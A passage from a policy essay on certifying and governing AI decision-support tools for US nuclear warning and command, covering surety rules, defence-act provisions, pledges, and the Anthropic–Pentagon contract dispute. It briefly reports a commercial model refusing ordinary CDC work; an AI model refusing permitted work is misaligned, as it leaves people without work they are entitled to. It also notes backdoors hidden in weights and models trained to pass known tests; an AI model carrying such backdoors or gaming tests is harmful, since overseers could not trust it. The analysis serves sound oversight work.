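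Readable models seem the better choice wherever they perform as well as opaque ones, and visible evidence is the best substitute elsewhere. Good test results are necessary in either case, but they aren't enough for a rare and catastrophic event.

### What to demand of each tool

A track classifier decides whether an object on the screen is a missile. Its developer should use a readable model or show how much better an opaque one performs. The display should give each sensor's assessment separately, distinguish a sensor that has not yet reported from one that has reported no detection, and flag any object unlike those the classifier was tested on. Shapley values can be kept in the certifier's file instead of on the display. The display should also show which single change would reverse the classification and let an officer reach the raw sensor reading in one step.

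Certifiers should then test the display as well as the model. They could give watch officers recorded tracks with planted errors and measure how many they catch, and how quickly, with and without each kind of explanation. If an explanation makes officers more confident without helping them catch more errors, the developer should remove it.

A briefing summariser turns reports into a few sentences. Each sentence should link to the original report, so that staff don't count a report twice when two summaries repeat it. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should copy the numbers and the words that express confidence, because a model that turned "possible" into "probable" could change a president's decision. Certifiers can split the summaries into single claims and check each against its source, a method that *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*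 uses for medical text. Their tests should include reports that contradict each other and reports that the model is likely to treat as false. During an alert, staff should ignore the model's account of why it left something out and read the original report.

**An option generator** proposes responses. It is the hardest of these tools to explain because nobody has a record of how its proposals would turn out. *AI In The Line Of Fire* describes a hypothetical one called Prometheus, which recommends a demonstration strike with a small nuclear weapon and gives it a "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness" and a 14.2 percent risk of escalation. No testing could support figures that precise. A real tool should list the assumptions behind each option, show which of them would change the ranking, and always include waiting as an option. It should also show how much its proposals vary from run to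 run.

A president has no time to examine any of this during a thirty-minute attack. Staff should do it in peacetime, when they can change an assumption that the tool marked as decisive and see whether its recommendation changes. An option that nobody has examined this way should not be presented during such an attack. In a slower regional crisis, staff might have hours to examine a new one.

### Disclosing the use of generative AI

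Shanahan's simpler proposal is that national security leaders should at least require explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in assessments used to develop nuclear options. This would apply most directly to the summariser and the option generator. Because AI can also influence nuclear planning from outside the nuclear system, the rule would have to cover ordinary intelligence reports, and the disclosure label would have to stay with the text whenever someone copied or summarised it.

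Disclosure takes only a few words, and there is some evidence that it helps. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which permanent disclaimers tended to improve how appropriately people relied on language models, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. A label would help most before a crisis, while analysts still have time to go back to the sources. A president who heard about it during a one-minute briefing could do little with the information.

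If staff start using AI for most of their writing, a bare label will appear on most documents and readers will stop noticing it. The label should state whether the model translated, summarised or judged the material, and name the person who checked the result. Someone would also have to check that staff applied it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and for independent auditors to check that they follow good practice. Auditors could sample finished assessments and trace each one back to its sources, which would show how often unlabelled AI text had reached nuclear planners.

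## What law and nuclear safety rules already require

A rule requiring analysts to disclose their use of generative AI would be new, but the American military already has strict rules for nuclear software and a growing number for AI. Few of these rules were written with purely advisory tools in mind.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. Statutes bind the Pentagon until Congress changes them. The Pentagon's own instructions, directives and manuals bind its staff and apply to companies through contracts, but the Pentagon can revise them or grant exceptions. Joint statements by governments and UN General Assembly votes are political promises that no court will enforce.

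| Rule | Force | Does it reach warning or decision-support software? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear surety programme and Air Force software criteria | Pentagon policy | Mostly no, unless the software can affect a weapon or its targeting data |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | Law, but only a statement of policy | Barely, since it concerns steps after the president's decision |
| Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act | Law | Clearly only if at least 500 people a year use it |
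| Sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Law | Yes, on security |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | No, it covers weapons |
| Memorandum NSPM-11 | Presidential order | Indirectly, by speeding up purchases |
| Senate committee's text for 2027 | Bill | Slightly |
| Statements by nuclear-armed states | Pledge | Depends on the wording |

### Rules for the weapon

The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Under its current instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the armed services must take measures to prevent four things:

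- a nuclear explosion from a weapon in an accident
- deliberate arming or launch without a proper order
- accidental arming or launch
- unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss, arming or launch of a weapon

The services must also certify procedures, people, equipment and software before nuclear operations begin, and keep evaluating them throughout the weapon system's life.

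A launch caused by a false warning could meet all four standards. If software mistook sunlit clouds for missiles and the president believed the warning, the launch order would be genuine, the crews would be right to obey it and every weapon would work as designed. The standards guard against a launch the president did not order, but not against one the president orders by mistake, which is the main danger of bad decision support.

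The instruction's definitions support the same reading. They define a "nuclear weapon system" as the weapon, the means of delivering it and the equipment, facilities, procedures and people that support them. The department defines NC2 separately and leaves its safety to a classified directive, so a secret rule might cover warning software. The public instruction addresses NC2 in only a few places. It assigns oversight of the physical security of important NC2 facilities, for example. It also has the Pentagon's testing director report independently on tests of whether NC2 systems would survive an attack, but neither task involves checking whether a warning is true.

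STRATCOM measures parts of the command system. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction treats NC3 as a system that the military can test, and it quantifies the reliability of command and control procedures. Because this figure is a probability about what crews will do, it belongs to the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and a high score would provide no information about false alarms.

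The digital wording in the fourth standard is new. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and officials updated them because new weapon systems rely more on digital technology. But the revised standards take effect only after the Pentagon issues implementing rules and the services revise their own. The Air Force was rewriting its software criteria in June 2025 and expected to publish them later that year, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). In July 2026 the published criteria were still those from August 2022, in which the fourth standard requires only "adequate security".

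### Which software needs certification

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) is organised around "critical signals", the commands that ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. Each signal starts with "human intent", when an authorised person acts to initiate it, and ends with an effect on the weapon. Software that can alter the signal between those points needs certification. Software that helps the person decide whether to act is used before the signal starts.

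The scope includes software that handles data to "monitor the use of" a nuclear weapon. The list of critical signals that clarifies this phrase contains only actions such as authorising, arming, launching and releasing. It does not include attack assessment, so a lawyer would have to stretch the phrase to cover a warning display.

The closest case to decision support is mission-planning software for aircraft, which the Air Force exempts from certification. It reasons that the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. By the same reasoning, an AI option generator would need no certification if an officer read its proposal and typed in the result. This is sensible if the officer checks the proposal first, but the exemption would still apply if the officer copied a list of coordinates under time pressure, with little chance of spotting a wrong one.

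Whether the rules apply to an option generator could depend on whether it sends its output directly to the weapon or a person types it in. Software that carries targeting data within the delivery platform should go through an independent evaluation, and software that only exchanges data with certified software may need retesting.

One provision on navigation shows what a stricter approach to warning might look like. If a weapon system combines two independent navigation sources that work on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and a radar, the Air Force may excuse each source from independent evaluation. But the software that merges them into a single position would most likely need the strictest check, because a mistake there would defeat the purpose of having two sources. The criteria don't extend this idea to software that merges infrared and radar readings into one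 attack warning.

### How certifiers would treat an AI model

If an AI model did fall within the criteria because it could affect a critical signal, it would have to pass a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, in which a separate organisation looks for sabotage as well as ordinary errors. The checkers must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developer. They devise their own tests and keep them secret from the developer. The developer may not hire former checkers to work on the same software for at least three years. At the end, the checkers should rebuild the software from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered.

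Secret tests would be very useful for AI, because a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it. The other parts of the check, rebuilding the software and reading its code, suit a learned model less well. Rebuilding a model would mean repeating its training, which usually doesn't produce exactly the same weights twice. Reading the code wouldn't reveal a backdoor stored in a neural network's weights.

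The Air Force also wants all source code to be "intelligible and easily audited", including code generated by another program. A neural network's code may be short and readable, but the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. The criteria count data files and outside parameters as software when they affect what a weapon system does, so certifiers could reasonably insist on auditing those numbers too. Nobody can yet do that thoroughly, though a scorecard of the kind Cynthia Rudin's argument supports would pass easily.

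Commercial models face a further obstacle because a developer may use off-the-shelf software only if its source code is available and the developer has reviewed it to the level that certification requires. A language model that its owner keeps secret and sells as an online service would not meet this requirement. Real-time operating systems have separate rules.

Software must also be unable to modify its own instructions. This would rule out a model that keeps learning in use if its learned numbers count as instructions. A cautious certifier would probably say they do, because they have the same effect. A model whose numbers stay fixed after training would not have this problem.

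**Retraining** would produce a modified version, which would need its own certification before going into service. The developer must put every change through the same testing as the original code. If the model needed a cross-check, the independent checkers would also have to analyse every component that exchanges data with it. Engineers can often work out what a changed line of ordinary code affects, but retraining can change all of a model's numbers at once, so certifiers could assume very little about the new version from the old one. The Air Force sets no number of trials, but showing a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000. Even at one an hour, those would take more than three years, so a developer that retrained the model every year would never finish them.

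Commercial developers often send out small updates as soon as they are ready, a practice called "continuous delivery". The Air Force forbids this for critical software that needs independent checking. It may allow it for other software on the same weapon system, provided that the other software can receive status reports from the critical software but can't send it data or commands. Under this arrangement, an AI summariser could be updated every week. Its mistakes could still affect an order, because the person giving the order may have read the summary.

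These rules would keep most modern AI out of the launch path. They were not designed for assessing advice, and a warning model could meet all of them and still be wrong about whether an attack is under way.

### What Congress has required

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 is the statute closest to the subject. It states as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. Those actions come after the decision, and the section sets no standard for the information on which a president decides. It also contains no detailed rules for carrying out the policy.

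The act for fiscal year 2026 sets more detailed duties for military AI in general, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) analyse the main ones in *The NDAA*. Section 1533 gives a Pentagon team until 1 June 2027 to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Congress left the department to set the standards that systems must meet.

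A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Systems used solely for research, development or testing don't count either. A specialised nuclear tool could easily fall below the threshold. If four command centres each had five crews of 15 people using the same warning software, it would have

4 × 5 × 15 = 300 users.

These staffing numbers are invented because the real ones are not public. But a tool for the STRATCOM commander's planners might have far fewer users, and one for the president's advisers fewer still. The threshold measures how widely people use a system, which has little to do with how much damage one wrong answer could cause.

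Basumallik and colleagues make the same criticism of military AI generally, noting that only a few people may have access to some of the most powerful systems. They also find it unclear how far the framework will govern smaller systems. The team must set assessment levels according to the risk of each use, so it could put nuclear tools at the highest level regardless of how many people use them, but Congress has not required it to do so.

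The threshold does cover a general-purpose language model that thousands of staff use for routine reports. Such a model could influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear system, which is Shanahan's main worry. But an assessment of how well it writes routine reports would not show whether it can safely summarise intelligence during a nuclear crisis. Assessors would have to know about that use and test for it.

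According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all AI systems the Pentagon uses, covering risks such as poisoned training data and unauthorised access. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and apply it, by amending its purchasing rules or in a similar way, to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning and tampering by adversaries. These are dangers for warning software, but even a secure system can give false alarms.

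Section 1513 also tells the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that it will weigh them evenly. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". A company's security duties will therefore depend heavily on what the Pentagon writes into its contracts, which have already caused a public dispute with Anthropic.

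Two other sections may matter for nuclear decisions later. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for AI in the intelligence agencies, whose reports help warning officers judge whether an attack is plausible. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced AI, including ways to preserve appropriate human decision-making. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, but as of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee.

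### Orders from the Pentagon and the president

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. Software that only advises a person does not need this approval because it isn't a weapon, though people often cite the directive as if it governed all military AI.

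"Appropriate" can also be read broadly. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that the phrase does not require manual control. A person who assesses the situation and decides to deploy a weapon may then let it operate autonomously. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, and since the 2026 act the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

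The Pentagon can revise the directive without a vote in Congress, though it must brief the defence committees within 30 days of a change. A revision could extend the directive to decision-support software or weaken the rules for weapons, so anyone relying on the directive as a safeguard should check which version is in force.

The latest presidential order, NSPM-11, mainly concerns speed. This national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days, which ended on 3 October, to update their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The framework for assessing models is due eight months after that deadline. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how officials will coordinate the two. Unless they do, the Pentagon could be using new models for months before it has decided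 how to assess them.

### The bills for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

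The launch ban would turn an existing promise into law, which is worthwhile because a later administration could drop the promise. But it would do little about decision support. A president who accepted an AI system's recommendation after ten seconds would still have made the decision, and so would not have broken the ban.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, introduced eight days before the committee finished its draft, would ban AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons. This comes much closer to restricting the tools that planners want. It could stop software from choosing targets for a president's options, or from finding new ones during a war, as Vaddi imagined. Much would depend on where targeting begins, because image-recognition software that finds a mobile launcher in a satellite picture may be used for intelligence one day and to supply a nuclear target the next. A broad definition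 would deprive analysts of a useful tool, while a narrow one would let AI shape the target list until the last step. The committee did not include Gillibrand's ban.

The committee's other two proposals would help investigators. A record of target selection would help them reconstruct an error if it contained the inputs, the model version and the output. If "logic" meant only a language model's own account of its reasons, the record might be wrong, since such accounts often misstate how the model reached its output. The incident repository would prevent a repeat of NORAD's failure to log false data before June 1980. But the committee wrote these provisions mainly for weapons and the use of force, and a near miss in a warning centre might not count unless Congress or the Pentagon said so.

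None of this was law in early December 2026. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). It was still awaiting passage. The Senate committee's rules would bind the Pentagon only if they were in the final text and the bill became law.

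### What governments have promised

The broadest pledge by nuclear-armed states dates from 2022. In a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond launch to warning, assessment and advice.

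Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in Lima in November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was important because China had not joined the 2022 paper, but it does not cover the information behind the decision. Either country could fully automate its warning assessment and still comply, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

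States at the United Nations have agreed most easily on general language. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 5 abstentions. A 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications was far more divisive. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly later adopted it. Most governments therefore support stronger promises about nuclear AI, but the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against the resolution.

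None of these texts defines "human control". The Air Force criteria come closest, with requirements that an inspector can test, but they apply only to the weapon. Before a final launch or release command, the software must have received two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. A single human action must be enough to cancel earlier commands. Designers should avoid a system that arms a weapon unless someone stops it.

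There is no equivalent for the decision itself. The pledges don't specify which person must be in control, what evidence that person must see or how long they must have to consider it. Nor do they specify whether a person who could have objected, but didn't, was in control. Suppose software classifies an attack, writes the briefing and ranks the options, and a president with six minutes to decide approves the first one. That would satisfy the Lima statement. Whether it satisfied the 2022 paper would depend on whether the officers who passed on the software's output had checked it and, if they hadn't, whether passing it on counts as "involvement".

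## What contractors should have to prove, and whether they may set limits

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, but they will buy much of the software those people use from companies. A briefing tool built on a general-purpose model usually involves three organisations. An AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. A prime contractor, the company with the main government contract, builds it into a product. A military command owns and relies on the product. For a specialised tool such as a track classifier, the prime contractor may train the model itself.

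Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon have produced an unusually detailed account of what each party in this chain knows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025, the military has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model Claude for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in Anthropic's tests, but it can't see what military users type. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version, and Anthropic only answers their requests. Once a version is in service, Anthropic cannot change it or switch it off. Updating it means replacing the whole model with a newly trained one.

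Nobody in such a chain has all the information. If a model kept mistranslating one phrase in intercepted messages, the command might notice the error but be unable to find its cause. The developer could look for the cause but would not know about the error unless someone reported it.

### Who decides what a model may do

The Pentagon's position is that elected leaders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier who dislikes this can turn down the contract. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the practical case for this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A military that depends on a product cannot plan properly if the supplier keeps control over some lawful uses of it. Voters can also remove a president, but not a company's chief executive. And a commander under attack has no time to find out whether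 an action falls within one of the supplier's exceptions. In the running example, a three-minute call to a supplier would cut the president's six minutes to three.

Developers reply that they may know of weaknesses their customers don't. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's conduct of operations. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load for similar reasons, and that limit does not give it a veto over where the air force flies.

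The comparison fits only part of what Anthropic wanted. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and testers can check that claim. Its objection to mass surveillance of Americans rested partly on the view that existing law had not kept up with AI. Knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority on whether the law is adequate, though the company can still refuse the business.

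A use can also be lawful even if the software can't do it safely. A president would break no law by relying on a summariser that sometimes invents details, so a contract that permits every lawful use doesn't establish that the summariser is fit for a nuclear briefing. The developer can't establish this alone, because it hasn't seen the classified conditions in which staff would use the tool. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an argument from the legal site Lawfare that Congress should set such terms, instead of leaving a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive to negotiate them.

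### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, got on well until late 2025. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

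That autumn, during talks about a new platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

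Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon's main document is a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had led the negotiations. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and might disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

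Anthropic answered that it could not access a model after delivery, had never objected to a particular operation, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By late March the government had largely dropped the claim about remote interference and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

As Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief, Hegseth labelled the company under two separate laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic. She held that the law before her, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, targets covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The day after Hegseth formally labelled the company, Michael emailed Amodei that the two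 sides were "very close" to a deal.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label on 25 September. That case involved a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny, two of the three judges read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" refers to deception and subversion. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

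On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is unfit for autonomous weapons, and Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

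### The question about a missile attack

A hypothetical attack on the United States came up in the talks, but accounts of it conflict. Albergotti reports that in early December 2025 Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were on their way and its models could stop them. A Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), describes a nuclear attack. In Futurism's retelling, the question was about shooting down a nuclear-armed ICBM, and a defence official characterised Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out".

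Anthropic's spokesman called the claim that officials would have to ask permission "patently false" and said every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence. Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration that dates the conversation to 4 December. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be partly true if Amodei spoke loosely in a meeting and the written drafts permitted more than he suggested.

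The question was about firing interceptors, which is a different task from advising a president. It still supports the Pentagon on one point, that no supplier should have to approve a use while missiles are in flight. But Anthropic could not have blocked such a use, because its limits were only contractual. The military could have used Claude at once and argued about the contract later.

### Other developers' terms

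Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI also had contracts to supply AI models to the military. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that by May Anthropic, unlike other model-makers, was refusing the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor, so he is a poor judge of it, and neither phrase describes what such a layer would do in a warning centre.

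For nuclear decision support, the two kinds of contract may differ less than the dispute suggests. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology to employ weapons, "nuclear or conventional", without human involvement. Both that condition and a lawful-use clause would permit software that sorts warnings or drafts a briefing for a person. The contracts would differ over a system that launched weapons by itself, which American policy currently rejects. If a later administration dropped that policy and no statute prohibited such a system, a lawful-use clause would allow it, but Anthropic's limit would still forbid it.

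AI companies' public usage policies commonly forbid customers from using their models to build nuclear weapons, but this does not help a command decide whether a model can summarise an attack warning. A useful nuclear clause would list each function, such as attack assessment or drafting options, and state whether the developer had tested the model for it.

The dispute may also discourage developers from admitting what their models do badly, which a command needs to know. Anthropic's competitors have seen what happened after it called Claude unfit for a military use. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology. The appeals court answered that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. A company's lawyers may not want to rely on that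 distinction when deciding what to include in a list of known failures.

### Duties before deployment

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that officials assess AI for confabulation, human factors and security before putting it into nuclear systems. In realistic conditions, testers would measure how often a model confabulates, or presents false content with confidence. For human factors, they would watch operators use the software while tired, distracted or under pressure. For security, they would stage attacks on the system and see how the model and its operators behave.

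The proposal sets no pass marks, and these would have to be strict. If a summariser invents something in one sentence out of 100, nearly 10 percent of ten-sentence briefings will contain at least one invention. Reducing that to one briefing in 1,000 would require an error rate of about one sentence in 10,000. To show that a summariser met that rate, testers would have to check about 30,000 sentences and find no errors.

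A bigger weakness is that the offices applying the framework would have conflicts of interest. The Federation gives the job to STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, but STRATCOM wants these tools, and the digital office awarded Anthropic the agreement to spread AI through the department. Judge Lin found a similar conflict in the Anthropic case. Michael wrote the risk assessment of a company he was negotiating with, although the rules gave that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Final approval of a nuclear tool should come from someone who neither wants nor buys it, such as the Pentagon's testing director.

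The table lists the Federation's proposal and seven other duties that a contract could include. The delays are rough estimates because nobody has published figures.

| Duty | Failure it addresses | Who would check | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Nobody has looked for invention, misuse or tampering | A body outside STRATCOM and the buying office | Months |
| Trials with operators under stress | Officers accept wrong output | An independent test team | One to three months |
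| Disclosure of data and known failures | Staff use the model where its developer knows it is weak | Cleared government testers | Weeks, if the developer kept records |
| Fixed versions | An update brings in a new fault | Nuclear certifiers | Weeks to years for each version |
| Access for government testers | A fault stays hidden inside the model | Government laboratories | Little beyond the tests themselves |
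| Incident reporting | The same fault recurs elsewhere | A central safety office | None before use |
| Support in a crisis | The software fails and nobody can restore it | The command, through exercises | Weeks |
| Liability | A developer conceals a fault | Auditors and courts | Longer contract talks |

A risk assessment could become paperwork that is completed only after the model it describes is out of date. The best protection is to start with the intended use, which changes more slowly than the models, and to set the passing standards before any company submits a model.

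Trials with operators can compare how the same officers perform with and without the software, though they cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack and they take scarce watch officers away from their posts. If officers perform worse with the software in an exercise at three in the morning, there is little reason to expect them to do better with it in a crisis.

Companies will object to disclosing their training data because the data are a trade secret and because no one could read a full list of what went into a large language model. Testers need only the answers to particular questions, such as how much of the data came from simulations and whether any test cases were among them. A cleared inspector could get these answers at the company's offices. The list of known failures is shorter and more useful, but an inspector can't easily tell when something is missing from it.

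The appeals court touched on fixed versions when it wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That is reasonable for office software, but a model in a warning centre should stay unchanged until certifiers have tested its replacement. The risk is that an old version may fail to recognise a new type of missile. A command could reduce that risk by running the new version alongside the old one during the tests, without acting on the new version's output.

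Testers should have access to a model's internal numbers so that they can look for faults that no prompt happens to trigger. The Pentagon's present method, as Judge Lin describes it, is to give a model realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and people. Developers will worry about theft, so testers should work on secure government machines. Government lawyers raised a deeper objection in the California case, arguing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If both statements are right, they are a good reason to keep every company's large models out of attack warning.

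The developer and the command have to report incidents to each other. A developer that cannot see its customers' prompts will not learn about failures in service unless the command reports them. The command will be reluctant to do so, because a report that its software misses a certain kind of track would be valuable to an enemy. It could send the developer only the model version and the type of error, and keep the full record for cleared investigators.

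**Support in a crisis** worries the Pentagon for good reason. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Anthropic and what losing access would mean. But the customer can also break off the relationship. After the president's order of 27 February, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. A contract clause obliging a company to help would do little if the company had gone bankrupt or the government had banned it. A stored copy of the model and government staff who can reinstall it would be more dependable.

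Support also requires that the model not refuse to work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A model trained to avoid discussing mass casualties might also refuse to work on a report of a nuclear attack, so testers should count refusals as failures.

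Holding a contractor liable for a nuclear war would have little practical effect, because no company could pay the damages and few claimants might survive. American courts also protect many military suppliers from design claims under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, but only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives companies a reason to disclose known dangers. A company that knowingly gives the government false test results to win payment can also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Liability for false evidence would therefore be more useful than liability for a catastrophe, although it would not cover a developer who never looked for the fault.

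### An evidence file for a missile-track classifier

Suppose a company offers STRATCOM a classifier that labels each track on a watch officer's screen "missile", "not a missile" or "unsure", without removing any tracks. An independent team tests it on data the government has withheld from the company. The pass marks are illustrative.

| Item | Evidence | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of use | List of the sensors, regions and conditions covered | Every listed condition has test data |
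| Training record | Source of each data set, and the share from simulation | No event is in both the training and the test data |
| Known failures | List signed by the company's chief engineer | Inspectors find no known failure missing from it |
| False alarms | 30,000 recorded quiet periods | There are no false alarms |
| Missed missiles | 300 real test launches | There are no misses |
| Confidence scores | 200 tracks rated 90 percent likely to be missiles | Between 172 and 188 are missiles |
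| Odd conditions | 60 cases each of sun glare, jamming, debris and a lost sensor | The label is right or "unsure" every time |
| Shared errors | 10,000 hard cases, with infrared and radar classified separately | At most four cases fool both |
| Tampering | The full model, and a staged attack by government specialists | No serious flaw remains, and the installed copy matches the tested one exactly |
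| Display | 500 planted errors with the software and 500 without | The results rule out a drop of more than five percentage points in errors caught |
| Working without it | Drills with the software switched off | Crews still finish an assessment in four minutes |
| Support | A stored copy and instructions | Government staff install it within a day, without the company |

The false-alarm test would show a rate below about 1 in 10,000. The recorded launches would show only that the classifier misses fewer than about 1 missile in 100, ten times the miss rate of the detector in the earlier example. Under this file, the classifier could therefore mark tracks but not delete them.

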